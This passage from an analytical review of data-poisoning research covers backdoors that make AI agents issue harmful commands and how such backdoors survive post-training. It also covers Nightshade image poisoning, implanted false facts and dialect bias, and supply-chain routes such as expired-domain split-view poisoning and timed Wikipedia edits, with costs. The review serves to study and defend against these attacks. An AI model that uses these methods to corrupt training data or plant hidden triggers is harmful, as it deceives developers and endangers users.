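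In both cases clean data dilutes the poison, so the theory supports the dilution view for damage to the model's general quality. This doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues' finding, because their 250 documents did no noticeable harm without the trigger. If both results hold at larger scales, an attacker could install a backdoor with the same number of documents as the corpus grows, while the side effects that might reveal it would shrink. The theory can't be used to quantify this for a frontier model, because $C$ and $a$ both changed with model size and during training in Halder and colleagues' experiments.

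### A backdoor in a model that issues commands

Writing gibberish is a very simple behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a more dangerous one, using a backdoor meant to make an AI agent issue a harmful computer command. This is the Berkeley, Illinois and Anthropic study that 凤凰网 covered in November 2026. The team trained three models from scratch, using the architecture of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. The team then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out a user's requests by issuing commands to a computer.

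Hu and colleagues used two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that the attacker would have to put where the agent would read it. The other was ordinary text that might well occur in a user's own request, so the attacker would not have to do anything after training. The table shows how often the final agents issued the command, averaged over three training runs.

| Parameters | Trigger | Prompts with at least one success in 32 samples | Share of single samples that succeeded |
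|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Ordinary text | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | Ordinary text | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | Ordinary text | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The figure that received the most attention, 92.7%, is the share of test prompts for which at least one of 32 responses from the agent contained the command. Hu and colleagues justify this measure by noting that a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The chance that the agent misbehaves on any one occasion is about 51%, as shown in the last column. 凤凰网 explained the counting method and cautioned readers not to conclude that commercial agents already have such backdoors.

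One column can't be calculated from the other. If every prompt had the same chance $s$ of success, at least one of 32 samples would succeed with probability $1-(1-s)^{32}$. For the largest model and the rare string, $s=1.8\%$ would give 44%, but the measured figure was 10.5%. The successes must have been concentrated in certain prompts or training runs. The success rate per sample did vary widely between runs, from 1.5% to 25.7% in the 1.7-billion-parameter models with the ordinary trigger.

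The attack became stronger as the models grew, which matches the general trend in the smaller classifiers. But all three models were trained on the same amount of text with the same amount of poison, so the table doesn't show what happens when the dataset grows. The content of the poison mattered at least as much as model size. The results above come from the more effective of two document designs. With the other design, the largest model issued the command in response to only 3.2% of prompts with the ordinary trigger, and almost never with the rare string, even in 32 attempts. The more effective documents were in ordinary prose, which would make them harder to filter out.

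### The constant number does not hold for every behaviour

Hu and colleagues also tested smaller doses, and these tests are the best available check on whether 250 documents are enough for behaviours other than gibberish. The next table shows results for the rare string after all the post-training, as the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 samples. In these runs, larger models were trained on larger datasets.

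| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | Not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | Not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

With the ordinary trigger, 250 documents had no effect at any of the three sizes, and 2,500 had no effect at the two sizes where Hu and colleagues tested that many.

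Document length explains part of the difference from Souly and colleagues' result. In this study 50,000 documents made up 0.01% of 100 billion tokens, or about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained only about 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the gibberish experiment. But 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, and the agent still issued the command for at most 1.4% of prompts. A harmful command that has to survive post-training evidently requires much more poisoned data than gibberish measured straight after pretraining. Souly and colleagues had expected that this might be so and listed the data requirements of more complex behaviours as an open question.

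The results in the bottom row don't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data matters for this behaviour. The number was the same in all three cases and the share fell from left to right, but success rose and then fell. Each cell is a single training run, and Hu and colleagues attribute the odd ordering of the 1.4% and the 0.8% to chance. Given how much repeated runs differed in the main experiment, even the 20.8% result might not recur.

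### Whether later training removes the effect

Researchers have tested several kinds of clean training after the poison, with very different results.

| Study | What the poison taught | Later clean training | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | Imitation and preference training | Up to 100% of prompts |
| Zhang and colleagues | False or biased comparisons, no trigger | The same | A consistent bias |
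| Zhang and colleagues | Compliance with harmful requests | The same | No measurable loss of safety |
| Souly and colleagues | Switch to German (Pythia) | More pretraining on clean text | A slow decline |
| Souly and colleagues | Switch to German (Pythia) | Examples of the opposite behaviour | Almost nothing |
| Souly and colleagues | Switch to German (GPT-3.5) | Examples of the opposite behaviour | Less than 30% |
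| Souly and colleagues | Compliance with harmful requests (Llama) | Up to 100,000 harmless examples | Almost nothing |
| Hu and colleagues | A harmful command (4 billion parameters) | Imitation, preference and reinforcement training | 50.9% of samples with the ordinary trigger, 1.8% with the rare string |

Continued pretraining on clean text weakened the backdoor only slowly. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia until the backdoor worked almost every time, then trained it for at least 1,700 more steps without poison. How fast the success rate fell depended on how they had mixed the poison in, but they tested too few mixtures to find a rule. In another run, they poisoned five batches shortly before the end of pretraining and then completed the original schedule. The success rate fell roughly logarithmically, so each further reduction took many times more clean training than the last. Meanwhile,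 the model soon stopped reacting to strings that only resembled the trigger, which would make the backdoor harder to find by accident.

Post-training can make a backdoor more effective. Before post-training, Hu and colleagues' largest model issued the command for 30.2% of prompts with the ordinary trigger. This rose to 92.0% after the model learned to imitate example answers, and barely changed during preference training and reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues think the rate was low at first because the model hadn't yet learned the format in which users and agents exchange messages, and that learning it let the model apply what the poisoned documents had taught it.

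They also write that both Zhang and colleagues and Souly and colleagues showed that poison in pretraining survives the first two stages of post-training. This is true of three of Zhang and colleagues' four attacks, but Souly and colleagues state that they did not assess realistic post-training. Their nearest equivalent was a simulation in which a switch to German stood in for bad behaviour, so they trained the models to answer German questions in English. This training removed nearly all of the backdoor from Pythia, and 50 to 100 examples greatly weakened it in GPT-3.5.

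These results suggest that later training removes the effect of poisoning best when it contradicts what the poison taught. Safety training contains many refusals of harmful requests, the behaviour that Zhang and colleagues' unsuccessful attack tried to undo, but ordinary post-training contains nothing about gibberish after a particular string. A developer who doesn't know that a backdoor exists can't write examples to counter it.

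Some evidence suggests the rule is not that simple. The Llama model lost its backdoor during fine-tuning on harmless examples unrelated to the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that their attack on harmful requests may have failed because their models, trained on only 100 billion tokens, were too weak to learn such a complex behaviour. They contrast their result with an earlier experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, in which backdoors survived safety training. Hubinger and colleagues had inserted those backdoors by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data, so the model may have learned them more thoroughly.

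None of these models went through the full training process of a commercial model. Developers now often add a stage of training on more carefully selected data between pretraining and post-training, as the Olmo 3 team did, and Hu and colleagues say that nobody knows how this stage affects poisoning. Their largest model has 4 billion parameters. They expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable but lacked the resources to test them.

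### Triggers and natural topics

For a locally dependent learner, a trigger that never occurs in the clean data marks a group with no clean examples to counteract the poison, however large the corpus becomes. A natural topic does have clean documents, and their number grows with the corpus if the mixture stays the same.

Suppose a topic accounts for one millionth of the text. A corpus of 12 billion tokens would have 12,000 clean tokens on that topic, and the 420,000 poisoned tokens in Souly and colleagues' attack would outnumber them 35 to 1. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, the ratio would be only 1.6 to 1. For a topic that makes up one ten-thousandth of the larger corpus, the poisoned tokens would equal 1.6% of the clean tokens on the topic. So a constant number of poisoned documents should not be enough for a natural topic whose share stays the same as the corpus grows, although it might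 be enough for a topic so rare that a large corpus hardly mentions it.

This is an inference from the theory of locally dependent learners, and none of the experiments with triggers tests it. Zhang and colleagues' attack on beliefs comes closest to testing it, because it worked on ordinary questions about products and facts, where the clean data presumably contained some correct information. But they used 100 million poisoned tokens for 100 comparisons, about a million each. They didn't try a smaller amount or report how much clean text there was about each comparison, so we can't tell from their result how much poison is needed to outweigh the clean text.

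## Rare topics in the training data of language and image models

Poisoning attacks on text and image generators give some evidence of how much clean training data on a topic protects it. These attacks target a natural group in the data, which can be a topic, a visual concept, a dialect or a named person, and make the model give false or slanted responses to ordinary requests.

### Concept sparsity

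A text-to-image model learns from captioned pictures. A developer may collect hundreds of millions of them, but only a small share will show any particular thing. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) call this concept sparsity, where a concept is a word for an object or a style, such as "dog" or "anime". They argue that to poison one concept, an attacker only has to outweigh the clean images of that concept and closely related ones.

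In LAION-Aesthetic, an open dataset of 600 million captioned images, over 92% of concepts each appear in the captions of less than 0.04% of the images, or 240,000. A model can also learn about a concept from images of related things, such as about dogs from pictures of puppies and wolves. When images with related words in their captions are also counted, over 92% of concepts still have less than 0.2% of the images each, or 1.2 million.

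Shan and colleagues write that a concept generally has only thousands of training images, which doesn't match these figures. Even "alien", the rarest of ten popular words they list, appears in about 52,000 captions. Each concept is a small share of this dataset, but most of the listed ones have many images. The average is in the thousands in the much smaller dataset on which the team trained a model from scratch.

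### How many images it takes to corrupt a concept

That model learned from 1 million captioned images, with an average of 2,260 clean images related to each of the 121 attacked concepts. The simplest attack added images with the wrong captions, such as cats labelled as dogs. According to an automatic classifier, 77% of the pictures the model generated no longer showed the requested concept with 500 mislabelled images, and 92% with 1,000. Human judges gave slightly higher figures.

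The poisoning ratio was about 0.22 in the first case and 0.44 in the second, so both attacks succeeded with false examples in the minority. Shan and colleagues explain that clean images vary widely and often have poor captions, so their effects on the model partly cancel out, while the poison examples consistently push it in one direction.

Their main attack, Nightshade, makes small changes to ordinary pictures with accurate captions, so that people see a dog but the model processes the image as something like a cat. About 100 such images were usually enough, less than a fifth of the number the simple attack needed.

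The team then added clean images of the attacked concepts and their relatives to the training set. The number of altered images needed for a 90% success rate rose in proportion, and averaged about 2% of the related clean images:

$$p\approx 0.02\,m$$

where $p$ is the number of poisoned images and $m$ the number of related clean ones. A concept with 2,260 clean images would take about 45 poisoned images, and one with ten times as many would take about 450. The table applies the same rule to some of the concepts in LAION-Aesthetic.

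| Concept | Images with the word in the caption | Images with the word or a related one | 2% of the related images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 52,000 | 72,000 | 1,400 |
| Anime | 162,000 | 216,000 | 4,300 |
| Dragon | 294,000 | 624,000 | 12,500 |
| Neon | 144,000 | 5.6 million | 112,000 |
| Portrait | 1.0 million | 19.7 million | 394,000 |

The last column extends the rule far beyond the dataset on which Shan and colleagues measured it, so only the pattern is reliable. The number of poisoned images needed here rose with the amount of clean data on the concept, rather than staying constant. Concepts with more related images were also harder to poison. "Anime" and "neon" appear in captions about equally often, but "neon" has roughly 26 times as many related images.

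Models that developers update with new data may be much more vulnerable to poisoning. Shan and colleagues took three trained models, including Stable Diffusion XL, and continued training each on 100,000 new images. About 100 altered images were again enough, although the models had already learned each concept from an average of 986,000 clean ones. Under the 2% rule, the attack would have needed nearly 20,000 altered images.

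The likely reason is that few of the new images showed the concept. If the update had the same mixture as the original 600 million images, it contained only about 160 clean images per concept. So the amount of clean data in the latest round of training may matter more than the amount in the model's whole history. This is consistent with the finding by Souly and colleagues that earlier clean training barely weakened a backdoor. Clean training after the attack also did little to remove the effect. After an attack with 500 altered images and further training on 200,000 clean images, Stable Diffusion 2 still failed on the concept 84% of the time.

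### Damage to related concepts

Poisoning one concept also harmed others that the model represents similarly. The next table shows how often Stable Diffusion XL failed to draw each concept after an attack on just one. Unpoisoned models failed less than 8% of the time.

| Distance from the attacked concept | Number of concepts | Failures, 100 altered images | Failures, 300 altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
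| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

An attack on "dog" therefore also damages "puppy" and "husky", so a user can't avoid the problem by choosing a related word. The damage can also spread to related terms that aren't close by word distance. After an attack on "fantasy art", the model also failed on requests for paintings in the style of Michael Whelan, a fantasy artist, but Van Gogh's style was unaffected.

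This spread of damage is an unwanted side effect for an attacker who wants to change only one concept. It is also evidence that real models do not behave like the idealized learner in the impossibility theorem, which treats groups as entirely separate. The same connections that let related clean images protect a concept also spread the damage to related concepts.

Shan and colleagues also attacked many concepts at once, using 100 images for each. With 250 concepts attacked, Stable Diffusion XL produced worse pictures overall than a model from 2017. But this took 25,000 altered images in an update with 100,000 clean ones, as large a share as older availability attacks needed.

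The team offers Nightshade to artists and companies who want to deter developers from using their images without permission, and counted 250,000 downloads in the first five days. How well it deters them depends on whether the altered images survive filtering. In one test, a filter that removed images with unusually high loss caught 47% of 300 altered images but also discarded 10% of the clean ones. The remaining 159 altered images were still enough for the attack. A filter that compared pictures with their captions caught 89% of the wrongly captioned images but again only 47% of the altered ones. Replacing all the captions with automatic ones lowered the attack's success rate by less than 6%.

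These 2023 tests provide little evidence about filters built specifically to recognize Nightshade, which Shan and colleagues left for future work. Because the tool is public, a developer can generate enough altered images to train such a filter. The attack had success rates of 72–90% with 200 images prepared on a different model from the one under attack, but all four models in that test were of the same generation.

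### Medical misinformation

In a January 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues added AI-generated medical misinformation to language models' training data. NYU Langone, the hospital system where team member Eric Oermann works as a neurosurgeon, describes the experiment as a simulated attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text. Corrupting 0.001% of the training data was enough to significantly increase the risk of harmful medical answers. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports a 4.8% rise in harmful answers to adversarial prompts.

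The poisoned share of a whole dataset is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the data covers the targeted topic. By the formula $p/n=\alpha\gamma$, poison at 0.001% of the data gives a poisoning ratio of 0.01 on a topic that makes up 0.1% of the text, but a ratio of 1 on a topic that makes up 0.001%. Successful poisoning at a ratio of 0.01 would suggest that a model is very easy to mislead, while success at a ratio of 1 would suggest only that it follows the evidence on an obscure subject. TechSpot noted that the result also matters for misinformation already online that nobody placed there to attack a model.

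The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on standard benchmarks. A broad benchmark may contain few or no questions about the claims the attacker changed.

The team therefore proposed checking the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation, the check detected 91.9% of the harmful content. The review also gives an F1 score of 85.7%, which combines the detection rate (recall, $R$) with the proportion of alarms that are correct (precision, $P$):

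$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Solving for $P$ gives about 80%, so roughly one alarm in five was false. In a hospital where harmful answers are rarer than in the simulation, a larger proportion of the alarms would be false. The check doesn't require access to the training data, but it works only on claims the database covers, and few other subjects have such a thorough database.

### False answers and the decisions that follow from them

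The measured damage to a language model also depends heavily on the question asked. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on statements that gave the wrong capital for certain countries, with 1,000 statements for each. The models assigned the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 95.8–100% of cases.

They then used the same models in a guessing game. A model answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether the capital was in a certain group of cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight cities. The rule picked the false capital in only 2.7–21.3% of games, 1.7–14.4 percentage points more than with models trained on matching true statements. These picks were only part of the harm, however. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, the share of correct picks fell from 88.1% to 61.7%, because some answers fit the true capital and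 others the false one, and this mixture often led the rule to a third city.

A general benchmark again showed almost no sign of the false training. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-9B, training on false statements about capitals lowered the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 4.39 points, but the drop after training on true statements differed by only 0.31 points.

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, 183 people in New South Wales faced legal action of various kinds, and police charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. Facebook posts claimed that police there had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The researchers trained a model on 100 passages from such posts, which made up 1.76% of the training text, and then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. It produced claims of arson arrests in 15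 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. With the misinformation, the count varied between training runs from 2 to 8 answers out of 12.

Only 7 of the 15 false answers contained the number 183. In another experiment, passages that gave the correct number but described the charges as "arrests for arson" still led to the false claim in 58.3% of answers. Searching only for the false number would miss such answers.

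Later correction worked better when the true facts had remained in the training data. In one version of the capitals experiment, false statements replaced the true ones. After training on corrections, the models again preferred the true capital, but the game ended on that capital only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. When the false statements had been added alongside the true ones, the game ended on the true capital 82.7% of the time after correction. An attacker who can add web pages but not delete other people's is closer to the second case.

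### A dialect as the target

In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine fine-tuned small language models on ordinary instructions mixed with 4 to 200 poisoned examples, each pairing a prompt in African American Vernacular English with a toxic or stereotyped response. They call the dialect a trigger and compare their method with earlier backdoor attacks, including one by Wan and colleagues in which about 100 examples made a model fail on any input that named a certain politician. Both are also subpopulation attacks, because prompts in the dialect and prompts about a politician are natural groups of inputs.

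Abbas and colleagues gave the resulting models prompts in the dialect and the same prompts translated into Standard American English, then scored the responses with Detoxify, a program that recognizes toxic language. The table shows the scores for two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.2. Higher scores mean more toxic responses.

| Clean examples | Poisoned examples | 1 billion parameters, dialect | 1 billion, standard | 3 billion parameters, dialect | 3 billion, standard |
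|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| 3,800 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 3,960 | 40 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 3,996 | 200 | 23.8 | 11.5 | 35.1 | 4.5 |
| 15,000 | 50 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 16.6 | 0.4 |
| 15,000 | 100 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 15,000 | 200 | 66.1 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

With 200 poisoned examples, the smaller model became much more toxic in response to the dialect than to standard English, which is good evidence that the attack can work. The evidence is much weaker for Abbas and colleagues' claim that larger models are more susceptible. The larger model had the higher dialect score in only three of the six poisoned conditions, and its score fell from 16.6 to 1.5 when the number of poisoned examples rose from 50 to 100. The table gives single values, with no estimate of how much they would vary between training runs.

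Because the number of poisoned examples stayed at 200, the experiment is also a rough test of dilution. When the number of clean examples rose from about 4,000 to 15,000, the dialect score nearly tripled in the smaller model and fell almost to zero in the larger one. Most of the clean prompts were probably in standard English, so this tests the effect of adding unrelated data, and the results are too erratic to show whether that weakens the poisoning.

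The team also asked GPT-4o to judge whether responses to dialect prompts reflected racial stereotypes. For the larger Llama model, it found stereotypes in 72% of responses at the 5% poisoning rate. For Qwen2.5, a model from Alibaba, the figure stayed between 32% and 42% at every dose from 4 to 200 poisoned examples. Such a flat result gives little reason to attribute the stereotypes to the poisoning. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may have misjudged some responses, and they tested only one dialect and a limited set of stereotypes.

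### True and false documents on the same topic

Research on how models learn facts can also help estimate how much poison a topic can withstand. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues measured how often a fact appeared in a model's training data by counting the relevant documents. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) examined an open language model at six stages of training and found that its chance of recalling a fact rose roughly with the logarithm of the fact's frequency. Going from 10 mentions to 100 would then help about as much as going from 100,000 to a million. But *LMEnt* (2025) found that frequency alone doesn't determine what a model learns and forgets, and suggests that when a fact appears in training and how the text refers to the people or things involved also matter.

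False facts show similar diminishing returns. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 40 false facts. The model's belief rate was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100, and only 32% with 500. According to *Believe It or Not* (2025), implanting a false fact typically takes 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and implausible facts take more. Zhang and colleagues' attack on beliefs used a million tokens per comparison, close to the low end of that range. The extra documents needed for implausible facts suggest that a false statement competes with documents about the same fact and with everything else the model has learned that makes the statement unlikely.

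Two studies varied the proportions of true and false statements directly. One of them, *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), trained very small models on problems for which a set share of the answers contained the same error. When true and false answers were equally common, the models preferred the false one in 52.8% of test pairs. This rose to 72.2% when false answers made up 60% of the total, 85.3% at 70%, and 90.4% at 80%. When false answers were the majority, the models therefore preferred them more often than their share of the training answers, but not always.

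If that pattern held for a topic in a large corpus, the number of false documents needed would grow with the number of clean ones. To make up a share $s$ of all documents on a topic with $m$ clean ones, the attacker needs

$$p=\frac{s}{1-s}\,m$$

At $s=60\%$, this is 1.5 false documents for each clean one. The 250 documents from the backdoor experiment by Souly and colleagues would reach that share only on a topic with at most 166 clean documents. Olmo 3's web documents, when divided into ten million topics, average 970 per topic, so a topic of average size would need 1,455 false documents. The 2% rule from Nightshade would require about 19. The two estimates come from different kinds of model and measure success differently, and the Nightshade images had the advantage of careful optimization. Still, the estimates differ 75-fold, so nobody can yet say how many documents would corrupt a topic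 of known size.

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested models that already knew the right answers. They continued training Qwen2.5 models of four sizes only on true and false statements about 52 facts. The models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time when a tenth of the statements were false, 27–33% when half were, and more than 55% when 90% or more were. (The abstract reports this last result for any share from 50% upwards, which the detailed results don't support.) At an even split, these models may have given the false answer less often than the very small models because of correct knowledge from pretraining, though many of their answers also fitted neither option.

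In one of their results, common, concrete facts shifted more than specialized ones under the same exposure, which fits poorly with the idea that abundant clean documents protect a fact. The common facts' earlier abundance evidently gave little protection once training concentrated on a few facts, much as Stable Diffusion's 986,000 earlier images per concept gave little during an update.

Adding clean data doesn't always weaken a poisoning attack. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning experiments with poisoned examples meant to give a model a particular persona. In both models it reports on, the persona appeared most often at intermediate proportions of poison, so some dilution made the attack stronger. The kind of clean data also mattered. With 200 poisoned examples and 4,800 general instructions, the persona almost never appeared.

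## How corrupted data can enter a web-scraped corpus

An outside attacker has to get poisoned data into a training set through the same channels as any other web content. Several parties handle this content between the web page and the trained model, and at most handovers nobody compares it with the original.

### Who trusts whom

| Party | What it does | What others take on trust | How corrupted data can get in |
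|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Serves pages and images from a domain | The content is the same as when someone last looked | A new owner takes over the domain, or a visitor edits the page |
| Crawler | Copies pages automatically | It received the same page as a human reader | The host shows crawlers something else |
| Maintainer | Publishes a list of addresses or a snapshot of pages | Everyone gets the same list, with accurate captions | An intruder alters the list, or the snapshot preserves a false edit |
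| Downloader | Fetches the listed addresses for a user | It saves what the maintainer saw | The program makes no check, or someone tampers with it |
| Repository | Hosts finished datasets | The file is the one the maintainer made | Someone uploads an altered copy |
| Developer | Filters and mixes the data and trains the model | The data was sound | Poison gets past the filters |

Carlini and colleagues assume that everyone after the host is honest, so their measurements leave out corruption introduced at later stages. The download software looks particularly exposed. A single program, img2dataset, generated 77% of the traffic to the domains they monitored, and an intruder who altered it could reach most people who download such datasets.

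Some hosts already show crawlers different pages from the ones human visitors see. Schneier's *AI Data Poisoning* describes a feature from the website-protection company Cloudflare that leads unauthorized crawlers into a maze of realistic but irrelevant AI-generated pages. Alden's *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* (2026) describes a free program that generates nonsense for the same purpose. Both are meant to waste the crawler operator's money, and neither targets a particular topic. Because of such tools, someone who checks a page in a browser may not see what the crawler copied.

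Data also enters a model through post-training, for which developers pay contractors to write example questions and answers. A contractor writes both the input and the label, and the dataset is far smaller than a pretraining corpus. Souly and colleagues needed 50 to 90 examples to install a backdoor in GPT-3.5, few enough for one person to write. However, a developer can record who wrote each example, which is rarely possible for text from the open web.

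Repositories such as Hugging Face let people publish datasets derived from other datasets. Carlini and colleagues found that few people download the largest image collections whole, because these mostly serve as sources for smaller ones. LAION-Aesthetics, for instance, consists almost entirely of images from LAION-2B-en. Corrupted images in a large collection can therefore end up in smaller ones whose users never dealt with its maintainer.

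A developer who uses one model to write training text for another must also trust the first model's training data, and the generated text usually has no record of which documents influenced it. Model-generated text can also enter the corpus without the developer's knowledge, as with Cloudflare's maze.

### Addresses that outlast their owners

Split-view poisoning exploits expired domains in a dataset's list of addresses. Owners register a domain for a short term, and when they stop renewing it, anyone can register it. The new owner doesn't need to know when the next download will happen, because every later download will fetch whatever the new owner hosts there. Criminals already buy the former domains of banks and software libraries to exploit the people and programs that still rely on them.

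In 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten image datasets and checked which expired ones were for sale. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 41,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). For $1,000, the share ranged across the ten datasets from 0.02% to 0.79% according to the paper's text, but from 0.01% to 0.61% according to its detailed results. The next table uses the detailed results, and its last column gives approximate values calculated from them.

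| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Available for $1,000 | Images available for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
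| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 |

Older datasets generally have a larger share of their images on expired domains. But COYO-700M has a larger share than CC-3M, which is four years older. Its maintainers took nearly a year to collect it, and on the day they released it, someone could already have bought enough expired domains to control 0.1% of its images for $1,000.

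An attacker can buy over a thousand times as many images in LAION-2B-en as in PubFig for $1,000, although they make up a smaller percentage of the dataset. If an attack needs a fixed number of examples, as some backdoors seem to, the larger dataset is cheaper to poison.

Shan and colleagues' attack needed poisoned images equal to roughly 2% of a concept's clean images. The 0.05% of LAION-400M available to an attacker would be far below that if it were spread evenly over all topics. The spread is probably uneven, though, since a single abandoned website may have supplied a large part of the pictures of some rare subject. Carlini and colleagues don't report the shares by topic.

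An attacker who buys a domain controls only the images, because the captions stay in the maintainer's list. To test whether controlling the images is enough, Carlini and colleagues replaced images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model that matches pictures with captions. Replacing 1,000 images per target, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the model assign a chosen picture to a false class for six of ten targets. In a second test, they made an image generator's safety filter flag harmless pictures as indecent for nine of ten targets. Both attacks targeted single images, so they don't show how well the method would work on a whole group.

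The exposure matters mainly if people still download these datasets from the original addresses. To check this, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset and recorded incoming requests, returning only error messages. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

### Edits made just before a snapshot

In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker controls a page only until someone corrects it. Wikipedia's editors undo most vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random time is unlikely to reach a training set. Wikipedia forbids crawling of the live site and instead offers snapshots, which it takes on the 1st and 20th of each month for the English edition. But the snapshot software copies the articles in a fixed order over nearly a day, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when the software would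 reach a given article.

They also used 18 months of editors' comments to estimate how quickly editors correct false edits. About 32% of corrections came more than an hour after the edit. From the two measurements, they calculated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would still be in place when the snapshot was taken.

The 6.5% figure is an estimate of the average chance per edit, since Carlini and colleagues never edited Wikipedia. An attacker who tried to corrupt that much of the encyclopedia at once would run into editing limits and blocked accounts. Repeated attempts on a few articles would succeed more often, and a false statement that no editor notices would not need to be timed. Carlini and colleagues expect less active articles to be easier targets, so obscure topics may be less protected here too.

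Of 35 other language editions of Wikipedia, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. Estimates of how much of an edition could be poisoned ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, which makes the timing of each snapshot more predictable.

How much this matters depends on the model. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words in BERT's training data but only a tiny part of the Olmo 3 mix. Datasets in other languages tend to rely on Wikipedia more heavily than English ones do.

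### Signs of real attacks, and the maintainers' response

An attack through an expired domain would give the domain a new owner and change its images. Carlini and colleagues searched for both signs in CC-3M and LAION-400M. In CC-3M, they found one match among the domains with more than ten images, but it belonged to a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. They found no match in LAION-400M.

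The team found no attack, but this is fairly weak evidence that none occurred. By August 2022, about 183 million of LAION-400M's images, or 45%, differed from the originals by the team's measure, and as far as the team could tell, most had changed for innocent reasons. They inspected only a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains with changed images. The search covered two datasets, ended in 2022, and could not have detected an attacker who had owned a website from the start.

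After a warning from Carlini and colleagues, maintainers added hashes to six of the ten datasets, including four from LAION. Carlini's team also gave img2dataset an option to check the hashes. LAION made the check optional because it also discards images that have changed for harmless reasons. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the frontrunning problem, but the paper reports no change to the snapshot process. Three more large datasets came out without hashes after the first version of the paper.

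The paper's reviewers objected that the attack reveals no new flaw because it works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that nearly all large datasets lack such checks, and that ordinary software attacks also succeed mainly where people neglect known defences. The reply is persuasive on the question of exposure, since a defence that nobody uses does not stop an attacker, however well known it is.

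Split-view poisoning mainly threatens image collections. Many text corpora, including Olmo 3's, contain the text itself, so a developer who downloads one doesn't fetch the original pages again. An attacker must therefore put the false text on a page before the crawler visits it.

### Protest and self-defence

Some people now openly try to get corrupted data into web-scraped corpora. The Poison Fountain project, for example, has done this with faulty code since January 2026. Futurism repeats a claim by a source of the technology news site The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies. According to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, the project was inspired by research on how practical data poisoning is.

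The project's intent is clear, but there is no public evidence that it has affected any trained model. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of the project's faulty code their crawlers have collected or how much survived filtering. The project also seems to target code in general, where clean data is plentiful. Olmo 3's data pool contains 137 billion tokens of code, so even a poisoning ratio of 0.1% would require 137 million tokens of faulty code. Faulty code could much more easily outweigh the clean data for a rarely used programming language.

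AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit forum founded in January 2026 that had 46,000 followers by August. Misinformation groups of this kind once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report falsely that President Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary relies on live search, so this case is not evidence that anyone corrupted a model's training data.

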